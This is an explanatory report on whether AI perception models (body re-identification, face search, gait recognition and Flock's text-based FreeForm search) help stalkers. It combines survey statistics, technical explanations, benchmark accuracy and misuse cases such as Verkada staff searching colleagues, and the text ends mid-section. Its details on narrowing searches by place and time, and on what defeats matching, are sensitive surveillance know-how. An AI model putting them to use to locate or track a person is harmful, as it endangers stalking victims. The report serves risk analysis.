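# AI perception models as stalking tools and what limits their misuse

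## How stalkers find people and what perception models do

Perception models are AI systems that identify who or what is in images, video or sound. Some recognize faces or license plates. Others match a person's body and clothing from one camera to the next, compare the way people walk, turn the lip movements of a silent speaker into text, or estimate where someone took a photograph. Police forces and phone makers use these models every day, but they could also help a stalker, and anyone can download many of them for free. How much they add to what stalkers can already do depends on what stalking usually looks like, which national surveys describe in some detail, and on how well recognition works outside the laboratory.

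### Stalking, doxxing and stalkerware

Stalking is a repeated course of conduct toward a person that causes fear or serious distress. Police in England and Wales record it only after at least two occasions or events, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). The US Bureau of Justice Statistics uses a similar definition in its survey, reported in the Department of Justice's 2022 report to Congress, *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking*. It counts people who experienced the same unwanted behavior more than once, or two different behaviors once each, if this caused them substantial emotional distress or fear for someone's safety, or would have frightened a reasonable person.

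The fear requirement can be hard to meet when the surveillance is remote, because a person watched only through cameras may never find out. The Home Office acknowledged in *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026) that stalking in England and Wales can be harder to prosecute when the victim shows no fear or does not know about it. The government plans a single new offense based on the perpetrator's behavior.

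Doxxing means publishing someone's identity, address or other personal details without consent. It is not always stalking, because the person who does it may never contact the victim again, but it makes those details available to anyone who wants them. Stalkerware is software that someone secretly installs on another person's phone or computer to monitor them. It does not need to recognize anybody, because the stalker has already chosen whose device to install it on.

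### How common stalking is, and who does it

ONS estimates that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.9 million, experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. Police forces recorded 142,918 stalking offenses in the year to June. The survey estimate for the previous year was 1.4 million, according to the Alton Herald's *Fewer stalking and harassment offences recorded in Hampshire*. Some of the difference may come from a change to the questionnaire, which ONS thinks probably affected the size of the increase in its domestic abuse estimates. Within those estimates, ONS found a statistically significant rise in domestic stalking, meaning stalking by partners and relatives.

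The latest yearly figures for the United States are older, from 2019, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)* page. About 1.3% of residents aged 16 or over, or 3.4 million people, were victims that year, and only 29% of them reported it to the police. The two countries use different survey questions, so the gap between 1.3% and 3.9% is weak evidence of which has more stalking. VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), a summary of a survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 22.5% of American women and 9.7% of men have been stalked in their lifetime. The CDC significantly revised the survey for that round, according to its *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions*, so comparing the results with earlier rounds would be risky.

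Most victims know their stalker. In the 2019 American survey, 67% did, with 25% stalked by a current or former partner, 38% by an acquaintance and 5% by a relative. Another 18% were stalked by a stranger, and 14% could not say what their relationship to the stalker was. The Alton Herald reports a similar share stalked by a partner or ex-partner in England and Wales, 22% in the year to March 2025. The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey's *2016/2017 Report on Stalking* gives a higher lifetime figure for women, with 43.4% of female victims stalked by a partner or former partner and 18.7% by a stranger.

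Estimates of how often stalkers use technology depend heavily on what is counted. In the 2019 US data, 80% of victims experienced some stalking with technology, most commonly through unwanted contact. Of these victims, 66% received calls, voice messages or texts, and 55% received emails or other messages online. About 29% said the offender had posted, or threatened to post, unwanted or personal material about them online. This is the survey's closest measure of doxxing, though it also includes rumors and private photographs. The US Department of Justice report counts 936,310 victims of cyberstalking, a little over a quarter of all stalking victims, using a narrower definition that excludes calls, voice messages and texts. In England and Wales, 39% of stalking victims in the year to March 2025 experienced cyberstalking.

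None of the twelve behaviors in the American survey is specific to recognition software, so the survey can't show how many stalkers use a perception model. It also dates from 2019, which makes it a poor guide to newer tools. More recent official writing is broader and vaguer. NCVPP's *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), a police assessment for England and Wales, finds technology in almost every area of such offending and lists artificial intelligence among the sources of new risk.

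### Four tasks and the access they need

A tool can help a stalker in four separate ways:

- It can name an unknown person, starting from a face or a photograph and ending with an identity.
- It can find where a known person is, for instance after they have moved away.
- It can follow a person over time, linking one sighting to the next.
- It can reveal what a person says or does.

The distinction matters because different stalkers lack different information. A former partner already has the victim's name and often knows their workplace, car and friends, so software that names strangers adds almost nothing. Someone who has become fixated on a passer-by doesn't know the person's name, and may need only that to find their address.

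The 2019 survey gives some idea of how stalkers carry out these tasks without recognition software. The table pairs several behaviors from the US Department of Justice report with the task each most resembles. The pairings are rough, and the same victim can appear in several rows.

| What the stalker did | Victims in 2019 | Closest task |
|---|---|---|
| Followed or watched the victim | 1,344,250 | Follow |
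| Pressed friends or family for the victim's whereabouts | 955,470 | Find |
| Monitored the victim's activities on social media | 873,850 | Learn what they say or do |
| Spied using devices, cameras or monitoring software | 610,180 | Learn what they say or do |
| Tracked the victim with an electronic device or app | 394,000 | Find and follow |

More than twice as many victims had a stalker who asked others about them as had one who tracked them electronically. The CDC's *Stalking* page also suggests that much stalking is physical, since 78% of female victims and 76% of male victims reported being followed, watched or spied on. Stalkers can use these methods instead of any new tool, and the methods cost little and need no skill. The table has no row for identifying an unknown person because the survey did not ask about it.

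A stalker needs access as well as a capable tool. A program that matched people across cameras perfectly would be useless to someone with no footage to run it on. The access a tool needs may be to cameras, to a reference database (a collection of faces or license plates with names or places attached), to the victim's own device, or to an official login for a system that the police or a company runs. Every case that follows depends on which of the four tasks the tool performs and what access it needs.

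### From an image to a match

Most systems that recognize faces or bodies follow the same steps. A detector finds each person or face in the picture and crops it out. A second model converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred. This model is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same person and dissimilar lists for images of different people. The software then compares the embedding of the query, the image the user wants to match, with the embedding of every image in the gallery, the collection it searches.

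A common way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For example, the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, and a system would probably treat them as the same person. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

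The last step is to decide whether the person is in the gallery. *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification* (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026) describes the common rule, which is to take the person in the gallery with the highest score, accept the match if that score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise report that the person is not in the gallery. The paper is about person re-identification (re-ID), which matches images of one person from different cameras by body and clothing. Researchers now often combine re-ID with face and gait recognition.

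An embedding contains no name, so a match identifies someone only if the photographs in the gallery have names attached. That kind of gallery is useful for naming people. A match in unlabeled footage shows only that the same person was probably in two places, which is useful for finding and following them. The recognition model learns to tell people apart in general, so one usable photograph is enough to search for anybody, including people who weren't in its training data.

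### Measures of accuracy

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is the right person. If a tester runs 200 searches and the right person comes first in 170 of them, rank-1 accuracy is 85%. It doesn't measure whether the right person was second or five-hundredth in the other 30. Some researchers therefore also count matches lower on the list. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), on a system that combines face, body shape and gait at long distance, uses rank-20 accuracy, which counts a search as a success if the right person is anywhere in the first twenty results. This measure may be more relevant to stalking by an acquaintance, because a former partner can quickly pick out the victim from twenty pictures.

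Mean average precision, or mAP, also accounts for how many images of the person the search recovers. Suppose the gallery holds three images of the right person, and they come out in positions 1, 3 and 6. The share of results so far that are correct is 1/1 at position 1, 2/3 at position 3 and 3/6 at position 6. The average of these is 0.72, and the mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. The same search gets a perfect score on rank-1 accuracy because its first result is correct. A stalker would need most of the sightings to follow someone through a day, so mAP is the better measure for that task.

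Both measures look at the order of the results and ignore the threshold. The false match rate fills that gap: it is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as a match. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but the system then misses more true matches, and any quoted accuracy means little without the setting that produced it. A rate of one in a thousand can sound harmless, yet it applies to every comparison, and a camera network makes a very large number of them. (Automated lip reading has no gallery to search, and researchers score it by word error rate instead.)

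### Closed-set and open-set tests

In a closed-set test, the person in the query is always in the gallery, so the system only has to choose the best candidate. In an open-set test, the person may be absent, and the system must be able to report that there is no match. *Open-set Person Re-identification* (2014) splits the task into two decisions, whether the person is in the gallery and, if so, who it is. The closed-set test is then the special case where the system accepts every query as someone in the gallery.

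*Person Re-identification* (2016), a survey of the field, noted that most existing work assumed the easier case, in which the person being searched for is in the gallery, and that recognition rates were low when few false accepts were allowed. Open-set testing, which includes searches for people who aren't in the gallery, is now routine in work on whole-body recognition. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) describes the open-set situation as common in surveillance. It fixes how often the system may return a match for someone who is absent, then counts how many enrolled people the system fails to identify.

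Searching a city's street footage for one woman is an open-set problem, because the searcher does not know whether she passed any of the cameras that day, and nearly everyone who did is someone else. According to *Re-identification = Retrieval + Verification* (2020), a useful answer must establish whether the target appears at all, which images show the same person, and whether the list includes every appearance. A high rank-1 score in a closed-set test does not directly measure any of this, and a search for someone the cameras never recorded still produces a top result.

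Poor images can make face recognition systems match the wrong person or miss the right one. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, note that systems with near-perfect accuracy on good images can return false matches in more than 20% of searches for people who are not in the gallery when image quality is poor. In their own tests, they used police-style portraits of 12,926 Black men and degraded the query images to imitate surveillance footage. As quality fell, a system using a threshold set on sharp images still rejected almost everyone who was not in the gallery, but it recognized fewer than 2% of the people who were.

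They instead ran ten separately trained copies of a face model and accepted a match only when all ten ranked the same person first. When the query images had only about five pixels between the eyes, this method found between 28% and 46% of the people who were in the gallery, depending on which gallery was used. When all ten copies agreed, they were right at least 97% of the time. A match from poor footage can therefore still be reliable, although most of the people one might look for will be missed. The gallery images were good frontal portraits, which a stalker may not have.

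Body matching is also difficult because, as Yao and colleagues point out, some people consistently get high match scores against images of others, so a single threshold for everyone produces false matches for them. Correcting for this, and weighting face, body and gait models differently for each person, cut the share of enrolled people the system failed to identify by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the three test sets contain only 151, 75 and 54 people, and each open-set trial treated a random fifth of them as strangers. The smallest set therefore had about eleven strangers per trial, fewer than pass a busy street camera in a minute.

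The errors also affect stalkers and the police differently. An investigator who trusts a false match may arrest the wrong person, but a stalker who knows the victim can discard wrong pictures by eye. The stalker also does not need every sighting. If the victim takes the same route to work each morning, a system that misses them on most days will still reveal the route within a week or two.

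## Matching a person across cameras by body and clothing

Person re-ID relies on body and clothing, so it can work when the person faces away from the camera or the face covers only a few pixels. The survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park et al., 2025) lists locating missing people and tracking criminals as the main uses of re-ID, but the method works the same way whatever the reason for the search. Whether it would find a woman who is avoiding a former partner depends on what she is wearing, which cameras she passes and who can access their footage.

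### From labeled crops to a ranked gallery

After a detector has cropped each person from the video, the software resizes the crops to a standard shape. *AIDA-ReID* (Iqbal, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses crops of 256 by 128 pixels. Researchers cropped the people by hand for several of the older test collections. Newer collections mostly rely on automatic detectors, whose mistakes make matching harder, as they would in a working camera system.

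To train the model, people label thousands of these crops with identity numbers that show which pictures from different cameras are of the same person. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. A network already trained on ordinary photographs turns each crop into an embedding, and further training adjusts the network to reduce two losses, which measure how wrong it is.

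The first is the identity-classification loss. It treats every person in the training data as a category and asks the model to pick the right one:

L_id = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the correct person *y* for the image *x*. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1.

The second is the triplet loss, which works on three images at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* of the same person, and a negative *n* of someone else.

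L_tri = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

The function *d* is the distance between two embeddings, and *m* is a margin the researchers choose. Suppose the margin is 0.3, and the anchor is 0.8 from another picture of the same person and 0.9 from a picture of a stranger. The order is already correct, but the loss is still 0.2 because the gap is only 0.1. Training keeps moving the matching pictures together and the stranger away until the gap reaches 0.3. Most random triplets are too easy to teach the model anything, so Iqbal and colleagues use the "batch-hard" version. For each anchor, it searches the current batch of images for the least similar picture of the same person and the most similar picture of someone else, such as a stranger in the same red jacket.

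The model trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. After training, only the part that produces embeddings is useful. At search time, the software ranks the gallery by distance from the query. Iqbal and colleagues scale all embeddings to length 1, so this ranking is the same as ranking by cosine similarity.

Many models also compare the body piece by piece. A widely copied design that Asperti and colleagues describe divides the network's internal map of the image into six horizontal stripes, roughly from head to shoes, and trains a separate classifier on each. Distinctive boots can then help match a person whose outfit is otherwise ordinary. But a parked car or another pedestrian may hide the distinctive stripe.

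### What happens when the clothes change

Neither loss requires the model to learn a person's build. The model learns whatever distinguishes the people in its training data, and if each of them wears one outfit throughout, it relies mostly on color and texture. Ye, Narayan and Patel (2026) argue in *Identity World Model* that this ties identity to things that change, especially clothing, and their results show how strong the dependence is.

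The table gives rank-1 accuracy for three models on CCPG, a collection of 200 people who reappear with a different bag, top, lower-body clothing or entire outfit. AP3D is a 2020 re-ID model for video. BiggerGait (2025) is one of the strongest recent systems and learns from color video of people walking. IDWorld is the new model that Ye and colleagues propose. The last two rows show results for models trained on a different collection, CCGR-MINI, and then tested on CCPG without further training.

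| Model | Training data | New bag | New lower clothing | New top | New outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP3D | CCPG | 91.4% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 53.4% |
| BiggerGait | CCPG | 97.5% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| IDWorld | CCPG | 97.9% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| BiggerGait | CCGR-MINI | 86.7% | 29.5% | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| IDWorld | CCGR-MINI | 95.8% | 41.2% | 65.2% | 39.4% |

AP3D does well when a person has changed only their bag, but its score drops 38 points when they have changed their whole outfit. A new top alone lowers the score almost as much. AP3D still finds the right person in new clothes about half the time, far above chance, so build, hair and other lasting features also carry information. Newer models appear to handle clothing changes when they are trained on people from the same collection, but they struggle again on unfamiliar footage, where even the best model in the table puts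 the wrong person first in six out of ten searches.

IDWorld is designed to compare people as if they were dressed alike. During training, image-processing software produces five altered versions of each person: a bare silhouette, the same pose in plain gray clothes, a side view, a back view and a close-up of the head. A separate recognizer learns from each type of image. IDWorld then learns to predict, from the original video alone, the internal features those recognizers would have computed, so it doesn't need to generate images during a search. Predicting the features takes 5.9 milliseconds per frame, compared with 67.1 when the images are generated. The system gives more weight to the silhouette and gray-clothes versions when two sightings differ mainly in clothing, and to the side and back views when the camera angle differs.

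Results on other collections vary too much for a single figure to fairly represent how well models match people who have changed clothes. After the same training on CCGR-MINI, IDWorld reached a rank-1 accuracy of 86.9% on the clothes-changing test of CCVID, a set of videos of 226 people. CAL, an older model designed for clothing changes, scored 73.9% on that test but had a mean average precision of 26.7%, because it often ranked one correct sighting first and the others far down the list.

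MEVID is closer to real surveillance. Its 158 people appear on 33 cameras, sitting as well as walking, in different clothes, and often partly hidden by other objects. After training on MEVID, IDWorld reached 64.6% rank-1 accuracy and 41.7% mAP on the same dataset. Ye and colleagues left much larger models out of that comparison, so a higher score may be possible.

A stalker's chance of finding a match therefore depends heavily on the age of the query picture. Someone who saw the victim leave home this morning knows what she is wearing, and ordinary clothing-based matching could work until she takes off her coat. A former partner searching for someone who moved away months ago has only old pictures. That search involves both new clothes and new cameras, the condition in which the models in the table did worst.

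### Accuracy on cameras the model has not seen

The three standard benchmarks are Market-1501 (1,501 people, 6 cameras), DukeMTMC-ReID (1,404 people, 8 cameras) and MSMT17 (4,101 people, 15 cameras). Duke University has since withdrawn its collection. Models are traditionally tested on new people filmed by the same cameras used in training. Asperti and colleagues judge that supervised models have little room left to improve on these benchmarks. They also warn that such models tend to overfit to their training data and struggle in new surroundings.

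Iqbal and colleagues measured the effect of new cameras by leaving one collection out of training and then testing on it. Separately, they trained models on one labeled collection plus unlabeled images from the target cameras, so that the models could adapt to the new conditions without anyone identifying the people in the images. The table compares the two approaches, with rank-1 accuracy first and mAP second.

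| Test cameras | Training data without the test cameras | Result on unseen cameras | Result after adapting to unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Duke and MSMT17 | 89.7% / 76.8% | 96.8% / 89.6% (from MSMT17) |
| DukeMTMC-ReID | Market and MSMT17 | 78.5% / 62–64% | 92.5% / 84.9% (from Market) |
| MSMT17 | Market and Duke | 57.8% / about 40% | 72.1% / 58.9% (from Market) |
| CUHK03 | Market, Duke and MSMT17 | 51.3% / 49.9% | not reported |

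The two result columns come from somewhat different training procedures, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what adaptation adds. The paper also gives two slightly different mAP values each for Duke and MSMT17. On MSMT17, accuracy rises from 57.8% for the first result to just 59.2% for the first ten, an oddly small gain. Iqbal and colleagues report 97.2% on Market-1501 for another version that adapts without keeping its original training images, but they list Market-1501 among the collections that version had already trained on, so the result is not a clean test on new cameras.

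A model that is nearly perfect on familiar cameras may rank the right person first only 50% to 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones, depending on how much the new place differs. The MSMT17 dataset is hard because it mixes indoor and outdoor cameras with varied lighting and weather, and a city would probably be harder still.

Lee and colleagues trace the problem to viewpoint, background and lighting. Their account of how networks standardize images shows why it is hard to fix. Batch normalization, a common step in these networks, rescales features using statistics from a whole group of images, and tends to preserve cues about the place, such as its lighting. Instance normalization rescales each image on its own and removes much of the variation in color and texture. That makes images from two cameras look more alike, but it can also remove what distinguished one person from another. For example,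 a network that learns to ignore the yellowish light of a lamp may also lose some of the color of a cream coat. Many systems therefore mix the two kinds of normalization, sometimes in proportions that the model learns.

Iqbal and colleagues instead imitate new cameras during training. They take the features of a person from one collection, remove the average and spread typical of that image, and put in the average and spread of images from another:

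*f*_new = σ(*f*_b) × (*f*_a − μ(*f*_a)) / σ(*f*_a) + μ(*f*_b)

Here *f*_a holds the features of the person, *f*_b holds the features of an image from the other collection, μ is the average, and σ is the standard deviation. The result should preserve the person's identity but change which camera the image appears to come from. A further loss penalizes the model if this change moves the person's embedding.

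Matching is also harder at night, because cameras that switch to infrared lose the color information that daytime matching depends on. Lee and colleagues treat matching between ordinary and infrared images as a separate research problem.

### Searching from a written description

A searcher without a photograph can use a written description instead. In text-based person search, one network turns the description into an embedding and another does the same for each image. Training places the embeddings of matching descriptions and images close together. The software then ranks the gallery images by similarity to the description, as it would with a photograph.

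Finding a person from a written description is hard mostly because the description is incomplete. *Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman seen from behind in a white shirt and black pants. The description omits what she is carrying and where she is, and the results include other women who fit it. People who search from memory tend to write short, vague queries like this.

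Qin and colleagues add a model that answers questions about pictures. It checks the top results in order against the description. When it accepts a picture, the system adds the model's answers about details such as hair and shoes to the description and ranks the gallery again. They first had to train the model on surveillance-style images, because its yes-or-no answers were otherwise often unreliable. They report improved results on four benchmarks.

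However, the extra detail comes from a picture the system chose, and the searcher may never have known it. If that picture shows the wrong woman, the longer description will fit her more closely. Qin and colleagues found that top results with higher similarity scores were more likely to be correct, and in the first round they refine only queries whose top result scores above a threshold. This makes the error less likely but cannot rule it out. No ranking method can recover a distinguishing detail that is missing from both the query and the footage.

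### Four true matches among a hundred false ones

Suppose a camera network records 100,000 sightings of people in a day, and 5 of them show the target. The system finds 80% of true sightings and has a false match rate of 0.1%. These rates are assumed for illustration and are fairly optimistic, given the results on unfamiliar cameras.

True alerts = 5 × 0.80 = 4

False alerts = 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100

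The system returns about 104 pictures, and 4 of them, or one in 26, show the target. An automatic system that treated every alert as the target would be wrong almost every time. Cutting the false match rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts from about 100 to 10, but the stricter threshold would also miss some true matches.

Knowing roughly where and when to look, as former partners often do, is an easier way to improve the results than using a better model. Limiting the search to a few streets and a few hours might shrink the gallery to 2,000 sightings that still include 4 of the 5 true ones. The same system would then return about 3 true matches and 2 false ones.

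Software can also directly use the time between sightings. Asperti and colleagues describe a method that learns how long people usually take to get from one camera to another, then combines the likelihood of the time gap with the similarity of the pictures. If two cameras are a kilometer apart and the sightings are one minute apart, the pictures are unlikely to show the same pedestrian, even if they match very well.

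The system reduces 100,000 sightings to 104 pictures, which no human could do. Someone could then look through those pictures in under nine minutes, at five seconds each. However, the false matches will disproportionately be strangers who resemble the target, and these will take longer to rule out.

Live alerts are more tiring to check than the results of a single search. A hundred false matches would arrive every day, and a stalker hoping to catch the victim at a particular place would have to judge each one quickly.

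### Flock's FreeForm search

Police in the United States already have a search of this kind. In August 2025, Flock Safety, an Atlanta company best known for its plate readers, announced that it would add natural-language search to its police products. Privacy advocates called this "abominable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025), while the company said the tools would help make society safer. Flock now has about 120,000 plate readers and cameras installed across the country, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

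Flock Safety's FreeForm feature lets users search for people by typing a description, and returns images that appear to match. The product page *Flock FreeForm* gives the example of a man in a blue shirt and cowboy hat. The search can include cameras belonging to other agencies, campuses, businesses and neighboring properties if the owners have agreed to share. Users can also restrict a search to particular camera zones and receive alerts when a possible match appears. These functions would also help a stalker with a login, because searching fewer places reduces the number of strangers in the results, and alerts reduce the need to watch footage.

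FreeForm can't search for people on every Flock camera. Flock Safety says person results come from enabled video feeds, and TechRadar notes that this kind of search needs a full video camera. The searches that journalists have examined were smaller than the one BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes, which covers the national network for both vehicles and pedestrians. That description could give the impression that a pedestrian is as easy to follow across the country as a car.

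404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found that police departments had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for specific people. The descriptions they searched for included a heavy-set man in a black and white hat, a person on a skateboard and someone in an orange vest and construction hat. Some mentioned the target's race or signs of political affiliation. These searches usually covered fewer cameras than license plate searches, though some covered many hundreds. The quoted examples don't show how often the searches found the right person, and none is a case of stalking.

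WIRED then reconstructed part of the interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's account of that work, the software includes an AI-powered watch list that lets an officer have part of a city monitored continuously until someone who fits a description, such as a person wearing scrubs, appears on video. Near a hospital, that alert could go off all day because the software would correctly match every passing nurse in scrubs. Officers can rate how relevant the results are, and the system uses the ratings to refine what it shows them.

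WIRED also found that the tool blocks some search terms, including ones related to race, ethnicity and religion, but 404 Media found race-based searches. Flock may have added the blocks later, or officers may have used wording that the filter missed. Such a filter addresses discrimination but would do little against stalking, because a stalker could describe the victim's green coat and gray dog, and the query would look just like a detective's search for a witness.

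A record of who made such a search and why could expose it. According to the agreement screen that WIRED found, the system records all queries and metadata for security and auditing. In December 2025, Flock removed officers' names from the logs it shares across its network, according to *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), an article on a site that campaigns against the company. Those logs matter more for plate lookups, which officers have used to stalk people, than for these searches.

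Flock says that FreeForm works without facial recognition and that access permissions, moderation, search histories and audit logs support responsible use. The lack of facial recognition limits someone who wants to learn a stranger's name. It protects a victim much less from a person who already knows her, and if that person also knows what she is wearing, a description may be enough to find her.

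### Who has the cameras

The most relevant case of misuse by insiders involved face search rather than re-ID. Verkada, a California company that sells internet-connected security cameras, had installed them in its own offices. In October 2020 the surveillance trade publication IPVM and then Vice reported that a group of male employees had used the system's face search in 2019 to find pictures of female colleagues, which they shared in a private chat channel with sexual remarks. According to the reports, the company first let the men choose between leaving and giving up some of their stock, then dismissed three of them after the story came out. The reports mentioned no criminal charges.

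The men's employer had given them the cameras, the software and a login, and they knew the women they were looking for, so they didn't need to break into anything or understand how recognition works. The reports describe harassment at work. They don't show that anyone followed a colleague outside the office, which the company's own cameras would not have covered. A shared camera network would cover more. Flock Safety markets FreeForm to retail security teams and corporate security centers as well as the police, so guards and store investigators could also misuse a search like this.

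A private stalker is in a much weaker position. He may be able to download a re-ID model, but his doorbell camera covers only the street outside his house, and a partner who controls the cameras in a shared home can watch the recordings without one. To follow someone across a town, he would need footage from many owners, and ordinary residents have no general way to get it. Even if he obtained a few clips, they would come from cameras the model wasn't trained on. The operator of a large network has weeks of unlabeled video from its own cameras and could use it to adapt the model. In tests by Iqbal and colleagues, rank-1 accuracy was 7 to 14 points higher with such adaptation.

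## Recognizing a person by the way they walk

Gait recognition matches people by body shape and manner of walking. If someone hiding from a stalker changes her coat, it could still identify her when clothing-based matching fails. It also works from behind or when a mask covers the face. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *DPAGait* that gait is hard to disguise or imitate. The best systems now put the right person first in more than 80% of searches on large real-world collections, but their accuracy drops sharply on footage unlike their training data.

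### From a video clip to an embedding

The software first finds the person in each frame and separates them from the background. This usually produces a silhouette, a small image in which the person is white and everything else is black. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses silhouettes of 64 by 44 pixels and trains on clips of 30 frames, a little over a second of ordinary video. A silhouette contains no facial features, so blurring the faces in a recording does little to prevent a gait match.

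Silhouettes also discard useful detail. An arm that swings in front of the chest disappears, because both are white in the image. Some systems therefore use a skeleton, which records the positions of the joints (17 in Lin and colleagues' system), or a body-part map, which labels each pixel as an arm, a leg and so on. Others fit a 3D model of the body with 6,890 surface points. Lin and colleagues draw the skeleton inside the silhouette and blend three consecutive frames, so each picture also shows some movement. On Gait3D, a collection filmed in a supermarket, this raised the rank-1 accuracy of an existing network, DeepGaitV2, from 74.4% to 81.1%.

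A neural network then computes features for horizontal strips of the body, much as in re-ID. It also has to merge the frames into a single embedding. A simple way is to keep the highest value that each feature reaches during the clip:

*z* = max(*f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*_T)

Here *f*₁ is the value of one feature in the first frame, and *T* is the number of frames. Suppose a feature responds to a wide stride and has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in three frames. The merged value is 0.9, which shows that a wide stride occurred but not when. GaitSet, a widely used model from 2019, treats the silhouettes as an unordered set, so it would produce the same embedding if the clip ran backward. Later networks such as DeepGaitV2 also compare neighboring frames before merging them, which preserves more information about how the limbs move.

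Training uses the same two losses as re-ID, and the search works the same way too.

### How much depends on movement

Gait recognition relies heavily on things other than walking style. A silhouette shows a person's build and the outline of anything they are wearing or carrying. A skeleton, which maps the person's joints, leaves out the body's outline, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the outline matters. In results collected by Lin and colleagues for the Gait3D dataset, DeepGaitV2 reached 74.4% with ordinary silhouettes, while the best skeleton model reached 38.1%. But on GREW, a larger dataset, the same two models almost tied, at 77.7% and 77.4%. Part of the difference may come from mistakes in locating the joints. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) notes that skeleton methods depend heavily on the accuracy of the software that locates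 them.

Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Where You Move*, mapped which parts of a silhouette most influenced an existing gait-recognition model and found that it gave more weight to the parts that move least. They argue that this makes such models sensitive to clothing and camera angle, because both change the shape of those parts.

A change of clothes makes people much harder to recognize by their walk. In *MMGait*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) filmed 725 people from ten angles as they walked normally, with their own backpacks, and after changing both their upper and lower garments. GaitBase, a standard silhouette model, ranked the right person first in 98.5% of searches for normal walks and 96.4% with a backpack, but only 61.0% after the change of clothes. The best skeleton model also fell, from 84.7% to 51.2%, even though skeleton data doesn't include clothing. Loose garments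 probably make the joints harder to locate.

Infrared images did better, at 78.8% after a change of clothes, perhaps because they suppress color and texture. Gait models can also match ordinary footage with infrared footage. Using silhouettes, Wang and colleagues got 95.7% for normal walks but only 45.3% after a change of clothes. Their cameras had a range of no more than ten meters.

### Indoor tests and real-world tests

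For years, the standard test was CASIA-B, an indoor collection from 2006 with 124 people and 11 camera angles. Huang and colleagues' silhouette model, Origins, reaches a rank-1 accuracy of 99.3% on it for normal walking, 97.4% with a bag and 90.3% with a coat. These scores leave little room for improvement, but the test is easy because researchers train on 74 of the people and the system only has to tell the other 50 apart. The coat test is also easier than a full change of clothes. GaitBase scores 77.4% on the coat test, compared with 61.0% for a full change of clothes in MMGait.

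The newer collections are larger or more varied. α-Gait, the model from *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, uses a language model's representations of phrases such as "mid swing" to help the network pick out the stages of a step. The table's last column gives the highest rank-1 accuracy in Lin and colleagues' comparison, which includes systems that combine several kinds of input.

| Collection | People | Camera views | People in the test | Origins | α-Gait | Highest in Lin and colleagues |
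|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait3D | 4,000 | 39 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| GREW | 26,345 | 882 | 6,000 | 80.8% | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| SUSTech1K | 1,050 | 12 | 850 | 86.9% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| CCPG | 200 | 10 | 100 | 88.6% | 87.3% | 92.7% |

Accuracy has risen quickly. GaitSet scored 36.7% on Gait3D and 46.3% on GREW. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 76.7% and 81.0%, almost the same as α-Gait. Huang and colleagues suggest in the α-Gait paper that models that use only silhouettes may be near their limit, because errors in cutting the person out of the picture affect every later step. The best systems in the last column get past this limit by adding body-part maps, skeletons or estimates of motion.

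Accuracy is also much lower than average in some conditions. On SUSTech1K's night recordings, Origins finds the right person in only 29.6% of searches. The best night result in Lin and colleagues' comparison is 63.1%, from a system that uses a dense map of points on the body. Ordinary street cameras have the same problem after dark unless they have infrared or good lighting.

As with re-ID, testing a system on a different collection from the one it was trained on lowers its scores even more. Lin and colleagues tested their full system, DPAGait, this way without any adjustment. It scores 81.6% on Gait3D when trained on Gait3D, but 26.3% when trained on SUSTech1K and 28.8% when trained on CCPG. The system trained on Gait3D scored 83.8% on CCPG when people had changed only their bag, but 15.0% when they had changed all their clothes.

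### GaitFace and the 100-meter test

Most public gait collections film people at short or medium range. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested gait and face recognition outdoors at distances of up to 100 meters. The study received funding from Frontex, the European Union's border agency, and imitated a border crossing. Seventy volunteers walked a set path in two sessions several weeks apart. They walked normally, while pretending to make a phone call, with a bag, and in a different jacket.

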